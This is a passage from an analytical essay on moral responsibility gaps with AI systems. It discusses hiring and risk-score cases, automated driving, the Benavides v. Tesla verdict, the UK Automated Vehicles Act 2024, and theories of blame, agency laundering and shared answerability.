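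An explanation could change this. If it showed that the system had counted April's race and gender against her, Herbert would know that following the recommendation meant discriminating. If it listed her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university was historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He could then check how the system rated similar candidates. He might still be unsure, but he would know that he risked discriminating.

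In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three because she has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and the system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so he cannot weigh the system's reasons against his own, and whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Even if he secretly wanted to damage the company by hiring the wrong person, he would not know whom to choose. Baum and colleagues infer that he is not directly responsible for the decision at all.

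This leads to a dilemma. The recommendation is pointless if Herbert already agrees with it or has conclusive reasons of his own. If he disagrees and his reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation might improve his decision, but without an explanation it undermines the responsibility he was there to bear. They say that in many such disagreements, a person can be directly responsible only if a suitable explanation is available. They favour explanations that give the considerations the system relied on, as a human adviser would.

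The first half of the dilemma seems overstated, because agreement from an independent source can rightly make a hesitant person more confident. The second half holds only if Herbert has no other way to decide whom to believe. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle the matter, but they reply that the human and the system may have equally good records, and that it is often hard to tell whether past decisions, such as hiring choices, were right.

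*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical case in which the AI's track record is clear. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI with a better record confidently diagnoses it as benign. The radiologist has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, and so defers to it. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Deferring wasn't arbitrary, so the radiologist doesn't have Herbert's problem. But it was also reasonable, which makes it hard to see what the radiologist should be blamed for. A good track record can therefore make a decision well-founded and also give the person who made it an excuse.

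### The judge as Herbert

A judge who has opened the court file is in much the same position as Herbert. The file shows that the defendant has attended every hearing, yet the score is high. The judge cannot tell from the file whether the score is mistaken or reflects something the file leaves out, since people with clean records sometimes abscond. In this case the score is based on two missed court dates that belong to somebody else, and a one-line explanation listing them would have exposed the mistake. Baum and colleagues' argument implies that, without such an explanation, the judge was not in a position to know that the defendant was being jailed for another person's absences.

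But the judge has options that Herbert lacks. The judge can ask the lawyers in the room what information went into the score. Many legal systems also presume that a defendant should go free before trial unless there is sufficient reason for detention. A judge who cannot decide whether to believe the score can fall back on that presumption, so the choice need not be arbitrary. And the argument does not excuse a judge who never opened the file, because that judge's ignorance, unlike Herbert's, was not innocent.

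The argument is more persuasive if the error is in the formula's weights, where neither the file nor the lawyers could reveal it. A track record would not help much either, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court, whereas a radiologist eventually learns whether a tumour was malignant. If the vendor had also tested the formula with reasonable care, there might be no one to blame.

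An explanation is less useful to the driver. A driver who looks at the road already knows that failing to brake means hitting the stopped car, and six seconds is too short to read an explanation. If the driver has an excuse, it is that the control condition for responsibility was not met.

A court can declare the judge responsible whatever the judge was able to know. Elden (2026) argues that institutions can assign a person formal responsibility for a decision even when that person cannot access its operative reasons, meaning the reasons that actually produced it. The judge signs the order, and the law treats the decision as the judge's own. If the score changed the outcome, however, part of the reason for the detention lies in a formula that the judge has never seen.

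The rule in *Loomis* that judges must give independent reasons for a sentence may not solve this problem. A judge can write down good reasons that did not determine the sentence. The judge would then be responsible on paper even if no one was morally responsible. Someone who thinks the judge stays fully responsible can reply that signing an order for reasons one cannot inspect is itself a fault. That reply is plausible when the judge was free to ignore the score, but less so when the court expects judges to use it.

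### Four kinds of gap

These arguments are about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think this focus is too narrow and distinguish four gaps.

- A culpability gap is an absence of blameworthiness. People act wrongly but have a legitimate excuse, because AI has made the outcome harder to predict and control. This is the gap that Matthias described.
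- A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their reasons and actions to one another. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI.
- A public accountability gap arises when public officials cannot explain and justify their conduct to a public forum, such as a court or parliament. As agencies automate, discretion moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Some American states used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes.
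- An active responsibility gap concerns the future. People who design or use AI may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that the product's effects on privacy are someone else's problem.

Moral accountability here is close to answerability, but there is a difference between owing an explanation and being able to give one. The judge still owes the defendant an explanation of the score, and what is missing is the ability to provide it. The judge and driver cases open different gaps:

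| Gap | Judge case | Driver case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | No gap, because the correct record was on the judge's desk | A gap if the driver could not have kept watching and no one else was at fault |
| Moral accountability | The judge cannot tell the defendant why the score was high | The engineers cannot tell the victim's family why the network missed the car |
| Public accountability | The vendor's secrecy prevents the court from fully explaining a decision to jail someone | No gap for the driver, who is not a public official, but possibly one for a regulator that allowed the system |
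| Active responsibility | A gap if the court never made anyone responsible for checking the score's inputs | A gap if the driver did not realise how hard it is to keep watching a reliable system |

The judge can thus be entirely to blame and still leave two other gaps open.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci disagree with Baum and colleagues about what would close the culpability gap. They think explainable AI is not sufficient, because an explanation may come only after the event, and only to a few specialists, which does not help anyone prevent the harm. They also think it is not necessary, because people can be to blame for using a system they know to be unpredictable. Their example is a properly trained military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission, where it unlawfully kills civilians. The same goes for a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can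 adequately predict its behaviour.

Both claims can be right about different people. The commander knows that the weapon is unpredictable, whereas Herbert, in the first version of the story, has good reason to believe the hiring system is fair. Opacity excuses Herbert only because it hides a danger he had no particular reason to suspect.

### Are harms without a culprit anything new?

Some philosophers accept that AI can leave a harm with no one to blame but deny that this is a special problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 version of this reply by Simpson and Müller. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided it reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as technically feasible.

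Opacity also predates AI. Lang and colleagues cite Alex London's observation that doctors often rely on an overall impression of a patient that they cannot fully explain, and prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. If doctors may practice this way, it seems unfair to hold a machine that performs equally well to a stricter standard.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable. But they think the comparison with bridges comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. We can excuse a bridge builder because we know roughly what reasonable care in building a bridge involves, but what counts as reasonable care with AI is the point in dispute. They also worry that a standard of technical feasibility leaves the decision to engineers, who may sincerely believe they did all anyone could expect. Partly for this reason, courts in medical negligence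 cases have been moving away from relying only on the profession's own opinion.

Baum and colleagues object that AI harms are unlike natural misfortunes. They compare April, who was harmed by an AI system, with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. Berta cannot justly blame anyone, but many people helped to set up and use the system that harmed April, and it seems that she should be able to blame one of them. This is a good reason to want someone to be responsible, but it does not show that a responsibility gap exists. Perhaps someone did wrong April, as the intuition suggests, in which case responsibility has shifted and there is no gap.

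### Is it enough to know the kind of risk?

Another reply is that the user has no excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car during the seizure and didn't know it was coming. But they knew it was a risk, weighed that risk, and chose to drive, so they are responsible. According to the chapter, the same is true of people who use self-driving cars or autonomous weapons. They can't predict the particular accident, but they know, or should know, that a self-driving car might hit a cyclist. A responsibility gap remains possible only where the consequences are unforeseeable or another condition for responsibility is missing.

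This is a better answer to Matthias than the comparison with bridges, because it shows that people can be responsible without being able to predict or control the final event. It also seems to apply to the driver, since hitting a stopped car is a foreseeable result of not watching the road. It applies less neatly to the judge, who chose to rely on the instrument but did not select it.

Defenders of the gap can reply that foreseeing a risk makes you blameworthy only if it was wrong to take it. Everyone who drives an ordinary car knows they might hit a cyclist, and we don't blame careful drivers for every accident. The driver with epilepsy had a special reason not to drive, whereas the radiologist had a special reason to trust the AI. Baum and colleagues argue similarly that if developers built the best system possible, and it performs much better than a human would, it is hard to say what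 they did wrong.

The chapter could still rely on its definition of a responsible person as someone who is a fitting candidate for punishment, whether or not punishment follows. But if that definition includes people who took a perfectly reasonable risk, it is weaker than blameworthiness, and a defender of the gap could accept it.

Baum and colleagues also disagree with the chapter about how specific the user's knowledge has to be. In the second version of the hiring story, Herbert knows that systems of this kind can have hidden biases. By the chapter's standard, he foresaw the kind of harm that occurred. Baum and colleagues think he still lacks the knowledge that matters, because he cannot tell whether rejecting April would wrong her. Perhaps both sides are partly right. He may be responsible for rejecting her based on an output he could not question, without being responsible for discriminating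 against her. How much blame he deserves for relying on that output would depend on how serious the known risk was and how easily he could have investigated it.

### Would a gap be bad?

Even if there are gaps in responsibility, they may not matter much. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two purposes of holding people responsible. One is to prevent the same thing from happening again, which a programmer may be able to do by repairing the system, without anyone being punished. The other is to affirm the victim's dignity, and the chapter suggests that this can also be done in other ways, such as a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon.

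Defenders reply that blame also affects how carefully people behave beforehand. Baum and colleagues point out that if only the developer could be blamed, thousands of users might follow the system's recommendations carelessly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that victims may be less likely to receive compensation, and that frustrated people may look for a scapegoat. Repair is also an uncertain substitute for blame when engineers cannot explain the failure, as in the driver case.

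Dignity is a harder problem in the judge's case. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues that outsourcing responsibility to AI in high-stakes cases risks degrading human dignity, and that it suggests giving up on our potential to see one another properly. A funeral may honour a dead soldier, but a defendant jailed for four months by mistake can reasonably want the person who ordered it to admit the mistake.

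Lang and colleagues accept that gaps exist and propose that clinicians, hospitals and programmers fill them by each voluntarily taking on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. This could give the patient's family someone to turn to, but it would not show that the radiologist deserved blame.

Baum and colleagues themselves would tolerate some responsibility gaps. If fully automated cars were clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies left no time to hand over control with an explanation, it might be better to accept that no one is responsible for some crashes. That does not yet justify a gap in the driver case, because a Level 2 system still depends on a human to catch its mistakes. A gap is even harder to justify in court, where the judge usually has time to ask for an explanation and the defendant's liberty is at stake.

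## The view that responsibility moves to makers and institutions

On a third view, most of the responsibility for a system's failure lies with the people and organisations that designed it and decided to sell it and, in the judge's case, with the court that adopted it, because they had the knowledge and control that the user lacked.

A carmaker can collect data from all its cars, while a driver has experience of only one. Suppose a system misses one stopped car in every 10,000. A driver who comes up behind ten a year will probably never see it fail, but a maker whose customers come up behind ten million a year can expect a thousand failures. The engineers still can't predict which car the system will miss next, but they don't need to in order to decide whether it is safe enough to sell or what to tell buyers.

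Makers and institutions also control what the user can see and do. Engineers decide whether a driving system uses a camera to check the driver's eyes, and whether it will switch on where it doesn't work well. A vendor decides whether a risk score comes with a list of the missed court dates behind it. A court can refuse to buy a risk-scoring tool whose formula is secret, or can check the tool's data against its own records, while a judge with a defendant waiting can do much less.

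Finally, makers can foresee over-reliance, because the research on it is decades old. If hardly anyone can keep watching a car that rarely fails, drivers can cite that as an excuse, but it also counts against a maker that relies on them to keep watching, because the maker has reason to think this safeguard won't work.

These points make a good case that makers and institutions are responsible, but they don't show that the user isn't. Responsibility moves away from the user, rather than being shared, only if the user also lacked real control or was innocently ignorant.

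### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the user of an automated system even when the user had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, but this protects the technology at the human's expense.

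Elish builds the idea on two accidents. The first happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes should have supplied more, but someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level. They inferred it from a connected tank that stayed full and concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

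Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error. But humans also designed the control room, and managers ignored the recurring clogs and cut corners on valve tests.

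The other accident is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

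Elish sees the same pattern in driving. In 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system was in control. Soon afterwards the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver, who may have been streaming a television show, might face charges.

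Elish describes whom the American public blames, which doesn't establish who deserves blame. Calling someone a moral crumple zone assumes that they had limited control, which needs separate evidence. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots should have had the time and knowledge to recover. They may have been at fault and also badly served by the design.

Two famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is either, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer.

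The driver case has the features Elish associates with a crumple zone: a sudden death, and a person at the controls who could have noticed that something was wrong. The judge had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did, because the correct record was on the desk.

### Agency laundering

Blame can also shift from a person in authority to a machine. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham compare this to money laundering, in which illegal cash is mixed with the takings of an honest business. They imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject without facing its supporters' anger. The chair appoints a committee of people who want the same thing, then tells everyone that the committee made the decision.

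Their definition of agency laundering has five conditions. A court that adopts a secret risk score could meet all of them:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity. The court is responsible for deciding who goes to jail before trial.
2. The agent ensures that some other process, person or organisation has a causal role in that area. The court puts a score in every file, and the scores influence who goes to jail.
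3. The agent credits this other party, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability. The court calls the score objective, or implies as much by using it.
4. This obscures how far the agent itself caused the result. Detention seems to follow from a measurement of the defendant, and people overlook the court's decisions to use this instrument and accept its secrecy.
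5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for what happened. When the defendant asks why they are in jail, the court replies that the score was high and offers nothing more.

Unlike honest delegation, laundering involves a failure to give an account. A chair who appoints a committee out of a sincere belief in departmental democracy only has to explain why they delegated, and can do so. Rubel and colleagues likewise conclude that the trial court in *Loomis* did not launder its agency, because the judge gave other reasons for the sentence and the higher court required courts to give such reasons in future. A court that deliberated properly but wrote only that it agreed with the COMPAS report would be laundering its agency.

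This conclusion depends on the judge's stated reasons being the real ones. Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge might have been confabulating, that is, sincerely giving reasons for a conclusion that the score had prompted. They answer that the judge would then have obscured the score's role but not the court's role. But the defendant would still lack a true account of the reasons for the sentence, which seems to be the wrong that their definition is meant to capture.

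Their example of a school district in Houston, Texas, is closer to the judge case. The district rated teachers with a secret formula based on students' test results, and got rid of between 20% and 25% of those it rated ineffective. It would not correct a mistake in one teacher's data, because rerunning the analysis would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores. If the court in the judge case had a similar policy, the other person's missed court dates would stay in the score even after someone noticed the mistake. Much of the fault would then lie with the court for accepting this arrangement.

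Rubel and colleagues add that claiming a responsibility gap can be a way to launder agency. Suppose a company sells a toy that learns to move around the home, without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. The toy injures a child, and the company says nobody could have predicted what it would learn. That claim draws attention away from the company's decision to sell the toy before fully testing it. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine gaps exist, but anyone claiming one should first have to explain the decisions that put the system into use.

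Laundering conceals responsibility without moving it. A court or judge that blames a score for a decision is still responsible for it. The concept therefore supports holding institutions to account without excusing individual judges.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

American courts have begun to divide fault between drivers and makers under product liability law, which covers harm from defective products and inadequate warnings. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, at night, on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot would have kept the car to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend,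 Dillon Angulo.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that McGee told police he had looked down and run the stop sign. He acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed, if he had been watching. He also said that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and that he had understood beforehand that it was his job, not the car's, to react to stop signs. But he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car, and Fast Company quotes him as saying in 2025 that he "trusted the technology too much."

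The same order contains a good deal of evidence against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee or brake. Tesla wrote in the manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers use it on roads like this one. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect driver inattention.

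Tesla also had data on McGee. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the final drive he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system. Whether or not anyone at the company had looked at the data, Tesla had designed a penalty that he could clear by pulling over and shifting gears.

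Other evidence favoured Tesla. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that turning Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have crashed even without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida also cites an internal Tesla survey in which nearly 7% of respondents thought the name "Autopilot" meant that the car could drive itself. If that share holds for all Tesla's customers, many people misunderstood the name, but the survey suggests that most did not.

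In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, according to Fintool. Tesla's bill was $243 million, made up of $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. (Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) gives the verdict as $329 million, apparently because that figure includes McGee's share of the compensation.)

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to set the verdict aside or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng Tech (2026). Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee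 in March, though its sponsor can reintroduce it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

If the verdict stands, it will show that a driver's admission of fault doesn't clear the maker. But the jury left two thirds of the fault with McGee, so the verdict doesn't show that responsibility moved from driver to maker. Legal fault also differs from moral blame. Fault might be divided differently in the driver case. That driver used the system on the kind of road it was meant for and didn't override it, but the maker had no record of 23 strikeouts to put it on notice.

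### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

A legislature can assign responsibility before a crash happens, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does for self-driving vehicles. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if one of its features allows it to travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the vehicle's equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. When the government authorises such a vehicle, it also names an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test.

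While the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the authorities can penalise the company, for example by fining it or withdrawing its authorisation. A company that withholds safety information from the authorities, or gives them false safety information, can face criminal charges. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car has insurance. They must also be ready to take over if the car signals them to, and they become responsible for the driving again once a set transition period ends. In 2025 the government said it would bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

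A Level 2 car can't pass the test, because its driver has to monitor the road. In the driver case, the driver would therefore have no immunity in Britain and could be prosecuted for careless or dangerous driving like any other motorist. The Act does give Level 2 drivers some indirect protection by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

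This follows a sensible principle that whoever has to watch the road is responsible for what happens on it, since immunity would defeat the purpose of having them watch. But as a result, the law protects people when they don't need to pay attention and leaves them liable when they must supervise a system that gives them almost nothing to do. Holding them liable is fair only if they are able to supervise under those conditions.

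### Do warnings settle the matter?

Tesla clearly tells drivers that driving is still their job. Each time a driver switches on Autosteer, the car displays a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. One could argue that an adult who understands this warning and ignores it has accepted the responsibility.

McGee's testimony suggests why this is too quick. He knew that stopping was his job, but he overestimated how likely the car was to do it for him. A general instruction to pay attention doesn't correct that mistake, and every uneventful trip reinforces it. Publicity can too. In one commercial, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage later turned out to be staged.

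A company that knows people ignore its warnings also can't rely on those warnings as a safeguard. After McGee's crash, the US road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's warnings had not adequately kept drivers attentive, and criticised a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". Because of its timing, this conclusion is poor evidence of what Tesla knew in 2019. The NTSB's earlier recommendations are better evidence.

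Business groups make the opposing case in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more safeguards: software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It argues that manufacturers are not insurers against every reckless customer, and that punishing a company for adding one safety feature without others will discourage companies from adding any.

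The Chamber speaks for businesses that could face similar claims, but some of its points are reasonable. Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might make cars brake for no reason and be hit from behind. Its argument is weaker against driver monitoring. Automated steering gives drivers a new reason to stop watching the road, so asking its maker to guard against that danger is not asking for an unrelated extra. The Chamber also cites an article on why warning labels may be pointless. If they are, that is a reason not to demand more of them, but also not to excuse a maker for having supplied some.

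### A judge is not a customer

Product liability protects buyers who can't be expected to test what they buy. A judge is a trained official whose job includes independent judgment. So even if much of the driver's responsibility moves to the maker, it seems that less of the judge's responsibility should.

Defenders of this view reply that a duty of office doesn't give a judge access to a secret formula or the statistical training to assess one. Other officials have duties too, including those who signed the contract, set the judge's caseload and decided whether anyone would check the instrument's data. If they gave the judge ten minutes per case and told judges to consult the score, they helped cause the mistake, and may be more at fault than the maker. A court that ignores a vendor's warning, such as Northpointe's warning about sentencing, can't put all the blame on the vendor.

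The objection mostly succeeds in the judge case because the error was visible in the file. If the error had been in the formula's weights, most of the responsibility would fall on the vendor and on the court that agreed to keep the formula secret.

### Would users stop taking care?

Baum and colleagues worry that users might grow careless if only developers could be blamed, which counts against moving all the blame to makers. Their worry is plausible, given the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to have a risk score because it protected them.

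But incentives also affect makers. If users took all the blame, a company would have less reason to pay for driver monitoring, or to stop drivers from clearing a strikeout at the roadside. Drivers already have a reason to watch the road, because they can die in a crash. McGee had that reason and knew he was responsible, and he still reached for his phone. He is only one driver, but his case shows that the prospect of blame doesn't guarantee attention.

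Dividing blame as the jury did would also leave both sides with a reason to take care. The worry about carelessness concerns the effects of blaming people, not whether they deserve it. If a driver could not have kept watching, blaming that driver to keep others alert would deliberately use the driver as a moral crumple zone.

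## The view that many people are responsible at once

The jury in *Benavides* divided the fault, assigning one third to Tesla and two thirds to McGee. On another view, a driver, an engineer and a regulator can each be responsible for the whole of a harm. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI produces "responsibility abundance", in which numerous people are responsible for the same harm. The difficulty is then deciding what to do about so many responsible people.

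By responsibility Kiener means answerability, not blameworthiness. The account that people owe, above all to those they harmed, consists of their reasons for acting as they did. (An eyewitness only has to report what happened.) A person is answerable for a harm if:

- they caused it or contributed to it, and
- they had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Anyone who meets both clauses is answerable, whether or not they were at fault. Kiener calls this strict answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law. But an answerable person can escape blame by showing that they took care, which wouldn't help a defendant under strict liability.

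### The lorry driver

The main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault. Williams used it to describe agent-regret, the particular sorrow of having done something terrible by accident. Kiener points out that the driver caused the death and, like everyone on the road, had an obligation to guard against hitting people. The child's parents can therefore demand an answer. The driver owes them one even if they already know the facts, though it may be only that the driver took care and could not have stopped in time.

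Other theorists of answerability disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. This driver doesn't endorse any reason for hitting pedestrians and has no grounds to drive differently in future, so Shoemaker concludes that the driver is not answerable for the death.

Kiener's argument for strict answerability builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner:

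1. A reason to do something doesn't disappear when we fail to do it, even if we had a good excuse. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.
2. The lorry driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and hit someone.
3. Shrugging the death off as bad luck can't be the next best thing. It would show disrespect to the family and add to the harm.
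4. Answering to the parents avoids this. It acknowledges the driver's part in the death and recognises the parents' right to demand something of the driver.
5. So answering is at least part of the next best thing, and the driver owes it.

The second step is the weakest. If the driver's obligation was to take care, the driver fulfilled it, and there may be no unmet reason left. Kiener accepts that the driver did everything one could reasonably expect, but relies on the mismatch between the purpose of the precautions and what happened. He offers the argument as the best explanation of how the driver ought to behave, not as a proof.

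Kiener's account explains why it would be odd for the parents to expect an apology from a passer-by who saw the accident, but not from the driver. A rival explanation is that the driver should talk to the parents out of kindness and because the driver can tell them what happened, but these reasons also apply to the passer-by.

### What ignorance excuses

Kiener's condition doesn't require anyone to know how a system works. The defendant in the judge case can ask why the judge ordered the detention and what the judge did to avoid a mistake, and the judge can answer both questions without knowing the formula. A judge who says "I relied on the score and never opened the file" may well deserve blame. If the error was in the secret weights, the judge might truthfully say that the file gave no sign of it and that there was no way to check further. Ignorance may then fully excuse the judge from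 blame, but the judge still owes the defendant that explanation.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) holds that accountability for what an AI agent does has to come from people who understand why the agent did it. Nobody could meet that standard in the driver case. Kiener's standard is easier to meet because people only have to explain their own reasons, not the machine's. But a judge can explain theirs fully and the defendant may still not learn why the score was high, so the moral accountability gap remains.

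### Who has to answer in the two cases

Several people or organisations seem to meet the condition in each case.

| Who | Contribution to the harm | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Ordered the detention | To consider the evidence in the court file |
| Court administration | Put the score before the judge without checking its data | To choose sound tools and check what goes into them |
| Vendor | Supplied a tool that counted another person's missed court dates | To test for mistaken identity and other errors |
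| Driver | Did not brake | To watch the road and be ready to act |
| Engineer | Helped to build the network that missed the car | To test the system and provide safeguards |
| Regulator | Allowed the system on the road | To keep safety rules up to date |

They needn't all be to blame. The engineer, for example, may have tested the network as well as anyone could. Three of the six are organisations, and Kiener (2023) counts collectives among the responsible. This is useful if the officials who chose the instrument have since left, because the court can still be responsible.

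The driver's part in the harm is an omission, and Kiener's article sets omissions aside. If failing to brake doesn't count as causing the death, the condition doesn't apply to the driver, the only person whose job was to watch the road. This problem can probably be fixed, because we ordinarily say that a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer contributed to the death.

It is harder to say where answerability stops. Suppose the carmaker trained the network on recordings of its customers' trips. Each recorded customer contributed very slightly to how the network behaves and, like all drivers, had an obligation to guard against crashes. Read literally, Kiener's condition makes each of these customers answerable to the dead person's family, which is absurd. Kiener could reply that their obligation covered only their own driving. But he assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system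 shares a general obligation to guard against its normal risks, and a narrower obligation would leave fewer people answerable.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands", the worry that responsibility gets lost among many people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes it as a case in which so many people at a company were involved in a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible for it. It adds that interacting AI agents create the same problem. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) also mentions a "problem of many things", meaning that the technologies themselves have many interacting parts.

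The phrase "many hands" covers cases where somebody is to blame but outsiders can't find out who, and cases where each person did and knew so little that nobody meets the conditions for blame. After the Herald of Free Enterprise sank, prosecutors charged seven employees of the ferry company with manslaughter. The case depended on whether it was obvious to them that a ship might sail with its doors open. This had happened before, but communication within the company was so poor that nobody could prove the defendants knew, and the case failed.

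A mathematical result suggests that some scattering of responsibility is unavoidable when people really decide together. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes Braham and van Hees's work on groups whose members separately judge options, such as job candidates, against several criteria. If such a group's decision procedure never leaves a responsibility gap and never fragments responsibility among the members, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the result. The theorem covers a particular kind of group decision, not the long chain of people behind a car, so it is only suggestive here.

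### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thinks a person can be fully responsible for something without being the only one responsible. People often speak of sharing responsibility as if each extra person left less for the others. He compares this to cutting up a pie and thinks it is a mistake.

Suppose any one of three checks would have exposed the mistake in the judge case and prevented the detention. A clerk had to compare dates of birth before recording a missed court date, an analyst at the vendor had to review possible mix-ups, and the judge had to read the file. All three knew their duty, had plenty of time, and skipped the check to go home early. The other two people's laziness doesn't reduce the clerk's blame to one third. If they had been careful, the clerk would still have neglected the same duty for the same reason. Each of the three is fully to blame,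 and would be even if a fourth official had also been lazy.

Compensation is different because the victim's loss is a fixed amount. In *Benavides* the compensation was about $129 million. Tesla's share was 33%, or about $43 million, and McGee's was 67%, or about $86 million. If the jury had put 10% of the fault on the local road authority, Tesla's and McGee's shares would have had to fall to a combined 90%, even though neither would have been any more careful. The punitive damages were separate from this total because they were punishment for Tesla's own conduct.

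Adding more people can still matter if it changes what each of them did. Two assassins might shoot the same victim in a case where either bullet would have killed, or in one where it took both. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, and that whether each assassin contributes more in the first case or the second depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each contributes less when it takes both bullets. If it means making a difference, each contributes more when it takes both, because neither bullet makes a difference on its own when either would have killed. On both theories, an assassin's responsibility depends on what their own bullet did. The first assassin is therefore no less responsible if the second bullet came from another murderer than if it came from a gun that went off by accident.

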